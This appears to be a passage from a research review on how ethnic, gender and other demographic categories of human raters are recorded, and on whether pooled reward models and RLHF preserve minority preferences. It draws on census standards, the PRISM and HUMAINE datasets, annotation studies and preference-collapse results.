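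The separate Hispanic question never worked very well. According to Keeter and colleagues, 42% of the people who answered "yes" to it in the 2020 census then gave their race only as "some other race". When it can, the Census Bureau moves answers written in under "some other race" into a standard category. It counts someone who writes "Haitian" and "Moroccan" there as Black and White, because it classifies Haitian origins as Black and North African origins as White.

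In 2024, OMB merged its separate questions on race and ethnicity and gave people of Middle Eastern or North African origin their own category. *The 2024 Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* lists seven minimum categories: White, Black or African American, Asian, Hispanic or Latino, Middle Eastern or North African, American Indian or Alaska Native, and Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander. Agencies must normally collect more detail within each category.

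Other lists divide people differently. The 2021 census of England and Wales had five broad headings: Asian, Black, Mixed, White and Other. Kirk and colleagues point out that the UK census puts Chinese, Indian, Pakistani and Bangladeshi people under Asian, and so uses nationalities as ethnic groups. Prolific's simplified question has much the same five headings, without subcategories. The table below shows where two people would probably fall on each list.

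| List | Someone of Moroccan origin | Someone of Mexican origin |
|---|---|---|
| US standard, 1997 | White | Hispanic, plus any race |
| US standard, 2024 | Middle Eastern or North African | Hispanic or Latino |
| England and Wales census, 2021 | Other, which includes Arab | White, Mixed or Other |
| Prolific, simplified | Other | White, Mixed or Other |
| PRISM | Middle Eastern / Arab | Hispanic / Latino |

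A developer that coded its raters by the 1997 standard could not tell whether Moroccan raters disagreed with the reward model, because their choices would be mixed with those of a much larger white group. An analyst can convert 2024 categories to 1997 ones by moving Middle Eastern and North African people into White, but cannot recover the newer categories from the older ones without the original answers. This is a good reason to record as much detail as privacy allows.

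Published coding rules also help. Census Bureau (2024) describes a list that assigns a numeric code to each detailed answer about race or ethnicity, and the bureau invited public comment on a revised version. People can therefore look up how Moroccans are classified and object if they disagree. PRISM's coders explained their general approach but relied on judgment for individual cases, so a second team might not reproduce all of their decisions.

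### The American standard in 2025 and 2026

The 2024 standard is still in force, but its future is uncertain. OMB (2025) confirmed that the standard still applied when it moved two deadlines in September 2025. Federal agencies now have until 28 September 2029 to bring their data collection into line, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) later reported that the government's chief statistician had disclosed a new review of the standard. OMB (2026) has since given agencies until March 2027 to submit their compliance plans.

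In September 2026 the Census Bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026) proposed restricting demographic questions on the grounds that the count should be "colorblind". The rule would bar questions about race, ethnicity and sexual orientation from the 2030 form, according to The Census Project's *Mayors, Businesses, Bishops, and Six Former Census Directors* (2026). Nearly 150,000 comments had arrived by the 2 November deadline, most of them opposed. Every census since 1790 has covered race, according to NPR's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026), which adds that the plan will probably face lawsuits and that a new administration could reverse it in 2029.

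This matters for preference data because census figures are the usual benchmark for a representative sample, as they were for PRISM's American sample. Without ethnicity in the 2030 results, a similar project would have to rely on old figures or smaller surveys. *Commentary Warns Census Race Question Removal Could Create Data Gap* (Grossi, 2026) reports a warning by Paul Starr of *The American Prospect* that the change would weaken the benchmarks behind most government and private surveys. The Insights Association, a survey industry group, predicts in *Proposal to End Race and Ethnicity Data in 2030 Census* (2026) that the change would "hobble" its members' work.

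The US government doesn't measure religious affiliation, so Pew runs a large reference survey every year and weights its other surveys to match. Researchers could do the same for ethnicity, but it would be expensive, and the estimates for small groups would be much less precise than a census count.

### One answer or several

A list also needs a rule for people who belong to more than one group. The 1977 American standard put a person of mixed origin in whichever category best matched how their community saw them. Since 1997 people have been able to select several races, and OMB (2024) encourages them to choose as many options as apply.

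Letting raters select more than one answer records more information, but it produces overlapping groups. Suppose 88 of 100 raters tick only "White", 8 tick only "Black", and 4 tick both. The Black group has 8 members if it excludes those who ticked both, and 12 if it includes them. If those four are counted in both groups, the group sizes add up to 104. The analyst could instead label them "Mixed", which brings the total back to 100 but discards the information about which groups they belong to.

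OpenAI's ethnicity figures for InstructGPT seem to come from a question that allowed more than one answer. The shares that Kirk and colleagues reproduce for the 19 respondents add up to about 116%, or 22 answers, so some raters must have been counted in more than one group.

PRISM gives each person a single ethnic label, and its "Mixed" group of 68 people could include both Alex and a Londoner who is Black and white. Kirk and colleagues' comparison of PRISM with earlier rater pools has no row for people of mixed ethnicity. Its "Prefer not to say/Other" row shows 11.5% for PRISM, but people with those two labels make up only about 7% of the sample, so that row must also include most of the 68. A reader could easily mistake them for people who refused to answer.

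The format of the question can change the measured size of a mixed group several-fold. Keeter and colleagues describe a 2014 Pew study in which the multiracial share of American adults ranged from 3.7% to 16.6%. The lowest figures came from counting people who selected two or more races on a standard list. Asking about the races of parents and grandparents gave a much higher figure, as did asking people directly whether they considered themselves mixed. In the census, the multiracial share rose from 2.9% in 2010 to 10.2% in 2020, and Keeter and colleagues attribute most of the increase to changes in the question and in how the Census Bureau processed the answers.

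Researchers who analyze AI preferences by ethnicity should not treat the size of the mixed group in their data as a fact about the population, because it depends on how raters were asked about their ethnicity. If two datasets give different results for mixed-race raters, the first thing to check is whether the question was asked differently.

### Questions about gender

Pew's telephone interviewers used to record a person's sex from their voice. Its self-administered surveys later asked, "Are you male or female?" After testing several versions in 2020, Pew settled on "Do you describe yourself as a man, a woman or in some other way?" Pew avoided the word "nonbinary" because many Americans do not know it. In a 2022 survey, 21% of respondents had heard nothing at all about people who use such terms.

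A long list of genders might please the few people it fits, but Keeter and colleagues warn that it could confuse everyone else. Even a low rate of confusion can distort the figures for a very small group. The 2021 census of England and Wales asked whether people's gender was the same as their sex registered at birth, and the statistics office later accepted that some respondents, particularly those with weaker English, may have misunderstood the question. If 1 in 200 people is transgender and another 1 in 200 is wrongly counted as transgender after misreading the question, half of the people counted as transgender will not be.

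PRISM's version lists "Non-binary / third gender" as an option, and 21 participants chose it. Its respondents all speak English and skew young, so misunderstanding was probably less of a problem. However, the question cannot identify transgender participants, because a transgender man, for example, may well select "Male". Adding "transgender" as a third option beside "man" and "woman" does not solve this, because many transgender people would still choose one of the other two. The generally accepted method is to ask separately about sex assigned at birth and current gender, and compare the answers.

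Official US data on gender identity are becoming scarcer. A January 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to list only male and female on forms that ask for a person's sex, and not to ask about gender identity. Under earlier Democratic administrations, NPR reports, the Justice Department had wanted a gender identity question on the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large annual survey. Developers can still ask their raters any lawful question, but they will have no official figure for judging whether 21 non-binary people in 1,500 is too many or too few.

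### Why one list fails across countries

Ethnic categories reflect the history of the place that uses them. In India, caste affects marriage, work and politics, and the government keeps official lists of Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, communities with a history of exclusion. The American standard has no category for caste. A Dalit (a member of one of the groups once called "untouchable") and a Brahmin could both type "Indian" into PRISM's survey and be grouped as "Asian", together with people from Japan and Korea.

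Brazil's census asks about "color or race" and offers white, black, brown, yellow and indigenous. "Brown" (*parda*) was the largest group in 2022, with about 45% of the population. It has no American equivalent, so different coders could put a brown Brazilian under Black, White, Mixed or Latino on a list made for the United States.

The label "Hispanic / Latino" in PRISM has a related problem. The dataset has 146 people born in Latin America and the Caribbean but only 122 people with that label, some of whom may have been born elsewhere. At least 24 of the 146 must have another label. Some, such as the one participant born in Jamaica, probably never thought of themselves as Latino. Others may be Chileans or Mexicans who typed "white" because people in a mostly Latin American country have little reason to mention that they are Latin American. They might have typed "Hispanic" if they lived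 in Texas.

Free text preserves these answers, which is an advantage over making everyone use one country's list. But it doesn't make the categories comparable, because the coders still have to choose a single set of groups for people from 75 countries.

For some analyses, Kirk and colleagues group participants by region of birth, keeping the UK and the US separate. Birthplace is much easier to code than ethnicity, but they acknowledge that grouping by region risks treating each region as a single culture. In PRISM, everyone in "Northern America" outside the US is Canadian, and a finding about Middle Eastern raters would be about Israelis.

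Comparing several datasets is harder still, because each may have used different boundaries. Even age was difficult to match when Kirk and colleagues compared PRISM with the earlier pools. OpenAI's summarization project reported ten-year age bands starting at 20, while most of the others used bands such as 25–34, so Kirk and colleagues put each figure in the row that seemed closest. A wrong guess about ethnicity could do more harm than an age that is off by a few years, because it could put someone in a different group altogether.

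A multi-country project might do better to ask people the question their own country uses, keep the detailed answer, and add a broad international grouping afterwards. Indian raters could then report caste and Brazilian raters color. Researchers would compare groups mainly within countries and pool them across countries only where the combined category was meaningful. But each national group would need enough members to analyze, and PRISM had too few, with fewer than 20 people from most of its countries.

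### Do fixed categories treat identity as an essence?

Some people object to being sorted into categories at all. In Pew's free-text experiment, one respondent wrote, "I am a human like everyone else," and another blamed racism on "having to be segregated into groups." Researchers worry more specifically about essentialism, the assumption that members of a category share some inner nature that explains how they think. A developer would make this mistake if they learned that Muslim raters preferred response B in the case of the sick mother and then gave every Muslim user answers like B.

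Kirk and colleagues share the worry, although they collected the data. They call demographic traits "neatly-observed but essentialising" and asked participants to write about their values so that the profiles would contain more than structured demographics.

The history of official categories supports the critics. Jones, Jensen and colleagues at the Census Bureau note that every American census has asked about race, but the design of the question has always changed. In 1790 the options were free white people, other free people and slaves. Boundaries are also hard to fix at a single point in time. In a Pew survey of Asian Americans, 126 respondents gave Taiwanese as their only ethnicity. Adding those who said both Taiwanese and Chinese, those born in Taiwan, and those with a parent born there would bring the total to 317. The size of the group should not depend so heavily on which question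 a pollster asks if "Taiwanese" names an essence.

The usual reply accepts all of this but holds that a category can be a human invention and still affect how people live. OMB itself calls its categories "socio-political constructs" and says it does not try to define race biologically. An employer can ignore applications from people called Lakisha without having a sound theory of race, and nobody can show that discrimination without sorting the applicants by race. MALDEF (2026), a Latino civil rights organization, told the Census Bureau that it relies on census data to investigate and win voting rights cases. Brookings's *The Trump administration wants to eliminate census questions on race* warns that eliminating them would hurt Native Americans in both rights and funding.

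The reply seems right, though limited. A developer can record which raters are Muslim without believing that all Muslims are alike. An analyst can report the average difference between groups along with the spread within each group, and a large spread would be evidence against essentialism.

The need to measure discrimination does not justify any particular list of categories. Classifying Moroccans as White, for example, made discrimination against them harder to see. The right category also depends on whether it is for a rater or for a person described in a prompt. Self-description makes sense for raters, because the aim is to learn how people who see themselves in a certain way want a model to behave. Categories for people described in a prompt should reflect how others perceive them. Pew found that Hispanic adults with darker skin were more likely to report discrimination, a difference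 that a single "Hispanic" label would conceal.

The Census Bureau has a different objection, which is that race is an "immaterial" personal characteristic in a count meant to divide seats in Congress between states. That argument does not apply to preference data, because there the question is whether people's backgrounds are related to what they choose.

A more practical objection is that detailed records can be misused. During the Second World War, the Census Bureau gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of Japanese Americans, which helped the government find and imprison them. A temporary change in the law had made this legal. A rater survey's promise of confidentiality may be no more durable, which is a strong argument for keeping detailed records only as long as researchers need them.

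Kirk and colleagues suggest that researchers could avoid predetermined categories by grouping raters who tend to like the same responses, regardless of their ethnicity or religion. This could uncover disagreements that no demographic list would reveal. But the groups would differ in their preferences by construction, so the difference alone would not show whether an existing minority was being treated unfairly. To find that out, researchers would have to check who was in each group, which would still require the raters' own answers about who they are.

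## Do people in different demographic groups prefer different responses?

Average preferences differ between demographic groups, at least on some topics, but a person's group is a poor predictor of which response they will choose. The evidence for average differences comes partly from PRISM and two newer projects, HUMAINE and Community Alignment, in which people compared AI responses. The evidence that groups predict individual choices poorly comes almost entirely from research in a related field, where raters label online comments as toxic or offensive. Choosing between responses is a different task, so those findings may not carry over.

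### Topics and rankings in PRISM

PRISM participants chose what to talk about, so Kirk and colleagues first checked whether different people start different conversations. Software grouped the opening messages by meaning into 22 topics, such as abortion, job search and recipes, and left 30% unassigned. For each topic, the team used a regression to estimate how much a participant's gender, age, birth region, ethnicity and religion changed the probability of raising it. The regression also controlled for the type of conversation (free choice, personal values or controversy).

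Eleven percent of the coefficients were significant at the 99% level, compared with about 1% expected by chance. The 11% seems to include the coefficients for conversation type, which was related to every topic except climate change, so the share for identity alone is probably somewhat lower. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did, and older people talked more about elections and travel. Black participants discussed climate change less than white participants did. Americans asked about abortion more than people from any other region.

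These differences are in what people ask, not which answers they like. The groups' questions also overlapped. Of the small clusters of very similar messages, 84% were at least as demographically mixed as random selection would make them. One cluster, around the question "Does God exist?", contained seven religious and seven non-religious people. Even within clusters like this, people disagreed about which responses were good.

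The second case study tested whether groups favor different models. It used 6,669 conversations from 1,246 participants, balanced so that everyone contributed equally to the three conversation types. The ranking method treats each pair of rated responses as a contest. It then simulates a walk that tends to move from losing models to winning ones, and ranks the models by how much time the walk spends on each.

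Rankings varied with the raters' region. Relative to their overall ranks among the 21 models, palm-2 ranked 4 places lower among participants in the US, llama-7b ranked 7 places lower in Asia, and mistral-7b ranked 7 places higher in Africa. But rankings also varied by chance, and random samples of 100 participants were so noisy that the top ten models came out nearly even. The African group, recruited mainly in South Africa, is probably about that size. The seven-place shifts are also the largest of many noisy estimates, so they probably overstate the real differences.

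Ranks can also make small differences look big. Suppose ten models have Bradley–Terry scores spaced 0.05 apart. If one group of raters' preferences raise a model's score by 0.25, the model climbs five places, but its chance of beating a previously evenly matched rival rises only from 50% to 56%.

Conversation topics might also explain some of the regional differences. Zephyr-7b did well in conversations about controversies and badly in those with no set theme, while claude-2 did the reverse. Kirk and colleagues found that refusals lowered a response's score, so a model that refuses to discuss abortion could score lower among Americans simply because they bring it up more. Balancing the three conversation types reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. But refusals and formatting together explained only 6% of the variation in scores, so most of the disagreement must come from something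 else.

### Age differences in HUMAINE

A much larger comparison, HUMAINE, gives firmer evidence, at least for age. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports that 23,404 people in the US and UK compared pairs drawn from 28 models. All three researchers work for Prolific, which benefits commercially if demographics matter, but they have released the data for others to check.

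Participants picked their own topic and typed messages that went to two unnamed models at once. After at least three turns they chose a winner or declared a tie. Petrova and colleagues analyzed the choices with an extended Bradley–Terry model that allows for ties and adjusts each model's score for the rater's groups:

advantage of A over B = difference in general skill + difference in adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics

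A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it came second and tenth for the same age groups.

Some of this movement must be random error, because many of the lower-ranked models were too close to rank reliably. But Petrova and colleagues recruited similar numbers for each group, so error should have moved the ethnic groups' rankings about as much as the age groups'. The extra movement by age is therefore probably real, and Magistral's fall in both countries also supports this. The study did not examine gender or religion.

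The formula adds the adjustments together, which assumes that being over 55 has the same effect on a Democrat as on a Republican. Petrova and colleagues tested this assumption on tie rates, which measure how often people couldn't choose. In the US, combinations of age and politics accounted for 7% of the variation in tie rates between groups, and combinations of age and ethnicity for 41%, although no combination moved the rate by more than two percentage points. Because the test covered only tie rates, it doesn't show whether intersectional groups prefer different models.

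HUMAINE also can't be used to separate lasting individual tastes from passing whims. It contains 119,890 judgments, but participants answered five questions about each pair, so they made an average of roughly one comparison each. If two young Americans disagree, they may have different tastes, or either might have answered differently the next day.

### When the responses are too similar

PRISM and HUMAINE might understate disagreement, because people can choose only among the responses they see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If every model offers secular comfort, the data won't show that the two groups disagree.

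The researchers, most of them at Meta, commissioned a survey of 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The samples matched each country's population on age, gender, education and region, and in the US also on race. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four responses to each. Three were written to differ on a known dimension of values, for example one traditional, one secular and one balanced. The fourth was the ordinary output of a Llama model.

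In all five countries, most people's choices averaged near the middle, but sizable minorities leaned each way. The researchers gave the same prompts to 21 language models. In English, nearly all the models' answers leaned secular and favored self-expression over security, a range that covered only 41% of the human participants. When a model produced four responses to one prompt, 60% to 80% of the sets of four contained no traditional response, or none that emphasized security.

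The spread among people is partly noise. Each participant probably saw about seven prompts on each of the two main dimensions, so someone who chose at random among the three written responses would often look mildly traditional or mildly secular. Still, the gap between the models and the people is too wide for noise to explain.

PRISM has the same limitation. Zhang and colleagues had an AI judge pick whichever of PRISM's original responses better fitted a given value, such as traditionalism. Training language models on those picks barely changed their behavior. When the researchers instead prompted a model to write four responses representing "diverse values", models trained with the same methods beat their original versions in about 70% to 90% of comparisons. The experiment used no human preferences, but it shows that PRISM's responses were often too alike to reveal a disagreement about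 religion or tradition, even if the raters had one.

The survey's main results describe variation within countries but do not break it down by age, gender or religion. They show that people want different things from a chatbot, but not how much demographics explain those differences.

### Fairness judgments about online comments

Agis Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024), in *Whose Preferences?*, also had people compare two texts, in this case online comments. They asked whether it would be unfair for a moderator to delete one comment and keep the other, for example when one insults Catholics and the other makes the same insult about women. Raters could answer that it would be unfair, that deleting the first would be easier to justify, that deleting the second would be easier to justify, or that deleting either one alone would be fine. The analysis combined the last three answers into "not unfair".

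The researchers recruited 1,000 people, half through Prolific and half through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, to judge 20 pairs each. The study used the 1,500 pairs that had divided earlier raters the most, so its results describe contentious cases rather than typical ones. Participants also guessed how the average American would answer.

Raters' own opinions differed significantly by age, politics and education. The odds that someone aged 38 or over would answer "not unfair" were 0.85 times those of a younger person. The odds ratio was 0.81 for independents compared with Democrats, and 0.79 for people with a high school education compared with those with a bachelor's degree. If 40% of younger raters answered "not unfair", for example, an odds ratio of 0.85 would mean that about 36% of older raters did.

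Gender made almost no difference. The paper's abstract lists race and LGBTQ+ identity among the significant gaps, but those two gaps were significant only in the guesses about the average American. The text also reverses the age result, describing younger raters as more supportive of equal treatment when the figures show that older raters were.

Agis Lerner and colleagues then used one group's labels at a time to train classifiers, programs that predict the label for a new pair. If groups have distinct views, a classifier trained on women's labels should predict women's labels better than one trained on men's. The table shows balanced accuracy, a measure on which guessing scores 50%.

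| Whose answers the classifier predicted | Trained on the same group | Trained on the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 62.0% | 62.7% |
| Men | 59.8% | 60.7% |
| Non-white raters | 55.6% | 58.4% |
| White raters | 66.5% | 58.1% |
| Under 38 | 60.5% | 55.0% |
| 38 and over | 59.1% | 62.9% |

Training a classifier on labels from the same group helped only for white raters and raters under 38. The classifiers' overall accuracy differed by more than chance would explain, so it mattered whose labels they learned from, but the differences didn't follow the pattern we would expect if each classifier had learned its own group's views. For lack of data, the classifiers were trained on the guesses about the average American, so they are weak evidence of what the groups themselves think.

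The researchers also combined the single-group classifiers by majority vote. For 9 of 24 intersectional groups, the combination was significantly more accurate than one classifier trained on everybody. These nine included some of the largest groups, so part of the gain may come from averaging several classifiers rather than from giving small groups more weight.

### Giving every rater a baseline

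The regression in *Whose Preferences?* predicts each judgment from demographics, with no term for the individual rater. Omitting this term is common, but it can make group differences look more certain than they are. If one strict 60-year-old labels 50 comments as offensive, the regression treats those labels as 50 independent pieces of evidence about older people, even though they all come from the same person.

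Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reanalyzed four English datasets with a model that avoids this. All four contain labels for offensive, toxic or hateful text, and none contains preferences between AI responses. The model gives each rater and each text its own intercept, or baseline:

rating = text's baseline + rater's baseline + effects of wording + effects of rater traits + interactions

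The rater's baseline is how sternly that person rates in general. In an interaction, the effect of one thing depends on another, for example if slurs raise older people's ratings more than younger people's. With hundreds of possible effects to estimate, Maurer and colleagues used a Bayesian method that pulls weak ones toward zero. They counted an effect as surviving if its 90% credible interval excluded zero. Under the model, this interval has a 90% probability of containing the true value.

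| Dataset | Raters | Traits that survived on their own | A surviving interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPQUORN (offensiveness) | 262 | None | Age with hateful words |
| MHS (hate speech) | 1,385 | None | Age with political ideology |
| D3CODE (toxicity) | 4,309, in two halves | Concern for protecting others from harm | Gender with slurs about prostitution |
| CTDP (toxicity) | Three subsets drawn from 10,958 | Opinions about the particular comment | Use of online forums with wanting the comment removed |

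No demographic trait survived on its own in any of the four datasets. The "care" score that survived in D3CODE comes from a questionnaire about moral values. In CTDP, the variables that survived were whether the rater thought the comment should be removed and whether they were fine with seeing it. Those opinions are nearly the same as the toxicity rating, so including them may have hidden demographic differences in the ratings that arise through those opinions.

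The effect of one demographic trait can depend on another. In MHS, older conservatives gave lower hate-speech ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger ones. These differences can cancel when averaged over everyone, so that age appears not to matter. But such interactions are easy to find by accident when there are many to test. Maurer and colleagues randomly split the D3CODE raters into halves and analyzed each half, and only about half of the surviving effects appeared in both.

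The team removed raters who chose "prefer not to answer" for questions about themselves or who gave several religions or sexualities. They say that missing answers complicate the model and that people's reasons for withholding information are hard to separate, though they accept that a refusal may itself be informative. Their findings therefore don't cover people who are reluctant to identify themselves. A similar rule applied to PRISM would exclude Dana and Alex from the earlier example.

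Differences between groups may still exist even though no effect survived. Maurer and colleagues repeated an older analysis of POPQUORN with and without the rater baselines. Without the baselines, non-binary raters scored comments 0.23 points lower than men on a five-point scale, with a standard error of 0.06, which is highly significant. With them, the difference was still 0.23, but the standard error rose to 0.21, so the data are compatible with non-binary raters being anywhere from 0.65 points more lenient than men to 0.19 points stricter.

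A standard error 3.5 times larger means that the 13,036 ratings were about as informative on this question as 1,000 independent ones. With about 50 ratings per person, the usual survey formula also implies that stable differences between raters account for roughly a quarter of the variation that the texts and demographics don't explain. People of the same age, gender, race and education evidently have quite different ideas of what is offensive.

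### Predicting one person from their group

Another way to measure the influence of demographics is to test whether they help predict an individual's ratings. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tried this in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, using toxicity labels from 5,002 Americans. The labels came from the CTDP dataset in the table above, which Fleisig and colleagues also used. The baseline system had a separate component for each rater, trained on that person's labels. The researchers then added components shared by everyone of the same gender, age band, education or sexual orientation.

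The additions made no significant difference. For women, the accuracy score was 62.2 without the gender component, 62.3 with it, and 62.4 when the researchers shuffled people into random "genders". But this was a demanding test, because the system already had about 20 labels from each person, so adding their gender was less likely to help. The ecological fallacy of the title is the mistaken assumption that what holds for a group on average holds for each member.

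In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) removed that advantage by also testing on people whose ratings were not in the training data. They trained a language model on five tasks: judging the intimacy, offensiveness, politeness and sentiment of texts, and the safety of chatbot conversations. The safety task is the closest to preference data, although its raters judged whether a conversation was safe rather than choosing between responses.

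For raters who appeared in training, adding their age, gender, race and education improved the predictions, and adding an ID number improved them much more. For new raters, demographics added almost nothing. The researchers traced the improvement from demographics to people with a unique combination of traits. If the data contain only one Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, those traits identify her as an ID number would. Predictions for people with common combinations did not consistently improve.

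This doesn't quite explain why Fleisig and colleagues got better predictions from demographic profiles. Nearly all of their profiles were unique and so could identify individual people, but ID numbers did worse than the text alone. If the profiles had helped only by identifying people, the ID numbers should have helped too. The two results remain in conflict, possibly because of differences in the data or the design of the models.

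### How a real difference can predict so little

Most of this evidence is consistent once we separate variation between groups from variation within them. Suppose two equally large groups of raters compare the two responses to the user with the sick mother, and 60% of the first group prefer B while 40% of the second do. Pollsters would consider this 20-point gap large, and with 1,000 people in each group it would almost certainly not be due to chance.

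Yet the gap accounts for very little of the variation in individual choices. For two groups of equal size, the share of the variance that lies between them is

(half the gap)² / (p × (1 − p))

where p is the overall proportion choosing B. Here that is 0.1² / (0.5 × 0.5), or 4%. The other 96% lies within the groups. Someone who guesses a rater's choice from their group will be right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A system like the one in *Beyond Demographics* could easily struggle to find such a weak clue, particularly if the gap appears on only a few topics.

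But 4% of the variance can be enough to reverse which response a reward model scores higher. A model fit to the first group's choices will score B about 0.4 above A, and one fit to the second group's will score A about 0.4 above B. A policy tuned on the first model would more often tell users to move home, and one tuned on the second would more often tell them to hire help. So demographics can matter a great deal for a reward model even though they barely help predict what a particular Muslim or 60-year-old wants.

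The lack of standalone trait effects in Maurer and colleagues' results is little reassurance, because the interactions that remained are the kind of effect that can change which response wins. In their model, a trait that matters on its own makes a group harsher or more lenient toward every text. In preference data, that would raise or lower the group's scores for responses A and B equally, leaving the Bradley–Terry probabilities unchanged. A group can change which response wins only through an interaction, by reacting more strongly than others to something that one response has and the other lacks, such as an appeal to family duty.

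Labels for toxic comments are still an uncertain guide to which interactions to expect in preference data. Raters of hateful text react to slurs, which a commercial chatbot seldom produces. Their ratings also depend mostly on the text. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) analyzed sexism labels on tweets and found that the variance linked to the tweet was 33.7, compared with 5.5 for the rater. When two chatbot answers are about equally good, the text may matter less and personal taste more, and demographics might then matter more or less than they do for slurs.

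Nobody seems to have published an analysis of preferences between responses that separately estimates the effects of topics, groups and individual raters. This requires several people to judge the same responses and each person to judge many. PRISM's participants mostly wrote their own prompts, and HUMAINE has about one comparison per person. Community Alignment, the open dataset that Zhang and colleagues released with their survey, comes closer. It has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters, half of whom completed at least 26 conversations, and at least ten people judged responses to each of 2,582 shared prompts. Ten people are too few to show what any one group prefers on a single prompt, but across all the shared prompts an analyst could estimate how much of the disagreement follows age, gender or ethnicity and how much is personal.

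## What does a single reward model do to minority preferences?

A pooled reward model gives each response one score, regardless of who is asking. When a small group of raters disagrees with the rest, its choices shift the scores a little, but usually not enough to change which response scores highest.

### Adding a minority to the pool

Suppose the raters who judge the two responses to the user with the sick mother fall into two groups. The majority, 90% of raters, picks response A (hire help) with probability 0.7. The other 10% pick A with probability 0.1, so they nearly always want response B (move home). If each group supplies comparisons in proportion to its size, the share that A wins is

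0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.64

A 64% preference for A corresponds to a Bradley–Terry reward gap of ln(0.64/0.36), so the reward model scores A about 0.58 above B. It would score A 0.85 higher if trained only on the majority, and B 2.20 higher if trained only on the minority. Adding the minority to the pool reduces A's lead only from 0.85 to 0.58, even though the minority is far more united.

If the minority's share of the data is m, A wins 0.7 − 0.6m of the comparisons. B therefore scores higher only if the minority supplies more than a third of the data. Even a minority that always chose B would still need to supply about 29%.

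Pooling barely hurts the majority. The pooled model's average loss on the majority's choices is 0.62, against 0.61 for a reward model of the majority's own. On the minority's choices, its average loss is 0.96, which is worse than the 0.69 for a coin toss and much worse than the 0.33 for a model of the minority's own.

This arithmetic applies to raters who judge similar prompts, not to the dataset as a whole. If mostly Muslims write and rate prompts that mention the user's mosque, the reward model can learn to score responses to those prompts as Muslims would. But in PRISM, clusters of near-identical messages come from demographically mixed users, which suggests that a prompt's wording often doesn't indicate the user's group.

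### Majority votes before training

Merging several raters' answers before training gives the majority a further advantage. If five raters from this pool judge the same pair and only the majority verdict enters the data, A wins about 75% of the time instead of 64%.

Researchers had noticed the problem in older labeling tasks. In *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021) compared individual raters' labels with the majority label in three text datasets. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For the emotion "disgust", 27 of 82 raters had a kappa below 0.3, so the majority label poorly reflected the labels of about a third of the raters.

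One collection of labels for whether texts were positive or negative also recorded the raters' demographics. White raters' average agreement with the majority label was 0.42, and Black raters' was 0.37. Gender and political differences were not significant. The racial gap is small compared with the standard deviation within each group, which was about 0.26. The published test also implies 2,390 observations, although the collection had 1,481 raters, so the p-value of 0.03 should be treated with some caution. Prabhakaran and colleagues left out groups with fewer than 50 members, including two Middle Eastern raters and one non-binary rater, so their analysis cannot show how well the majority label represented the people most likely to be outvoted.

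### How a 64% preference becomes a single answer

The pooled reward model still reflects some of the disagreement, because A's lead is modest, but the policy can lose even that. If training only maximizes the average reward, the best policy always answers A, however small A's lead, because every B lowers the average. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, illustrate this with a 51–49 split and call the near-total loss of minority preferences "preference collapse".

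In practice, with the usual penalty of strength β for drifting away from the starting model, the best policy follows a known formula:

probability of a response ∝ (its probability under the starting model) × exp(score / β)

The table applies the formula to the example, assuming that A and B are the only possible responses.

| Penalty strength β | Policy answers A, if the starting model did so 50% of the time | Policy answers A, if the starting model did so 20% of the time |
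|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 76% | 44% |
| 0.1 | 99.7% | 98.7% |

The policy reproduces the raters' 64% only when β is 1 and the starting model is neutral. With a strong penalty, the policy keeps the starting model's biases, and Xiao and colleagues stress that this happens even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. With a weak penalty, the policy almost always chooses A.

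Later work broadly agrees about the cause. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the pressure toward a single answer comes from maximizing average reward, and the penalty only counteracts that pressure, so developers have to tune it carefully. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also links collapse to small values of β, though for tasks where an answer is either valid or invalid. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalty prevents collapse, in the sense that every response the starting model could give keeps some probability. But at a β of 0.1, response B keeps only 0.3%, so hardly any user would see it.

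Users would not necessarily be better off with more variety. A policy that always answers A gives 70% of majority users and 10% of minority users the response they would have picked, or 64% of users overall. A policy that answers A at random 64% of the time does so for 56% of the majority and 39% of the minority, or 54% overall. Randomizing helps the minority a lot but lowers the overall rate, so which policy is better depends on how much weight each group should get. Neither policy gives most minority users the response they want.

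### Pooling as a vote

Pooled training amounts to majority rule when there are only two responses. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, with more responses, it ranks them by Borda count, which is a response's average chance of beating the others. Their theorem covers any "hidden context", meaning anything that affects people's choices but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity.

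Under a Borda count, the winner can depend on how often raters see a response that is nobody's first choice. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two equally large groups. One group values three responses at 6, 1 and 4, and the other values them at 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average value, at 5, followed by the first at 4.5. The two are almost level when compared directly, but the first beats the third 57% of the time, while the second beats it 52% of the time. The second response wins if the third makes up 2% of the responses that raters see, but the first wins if that share is 4%.

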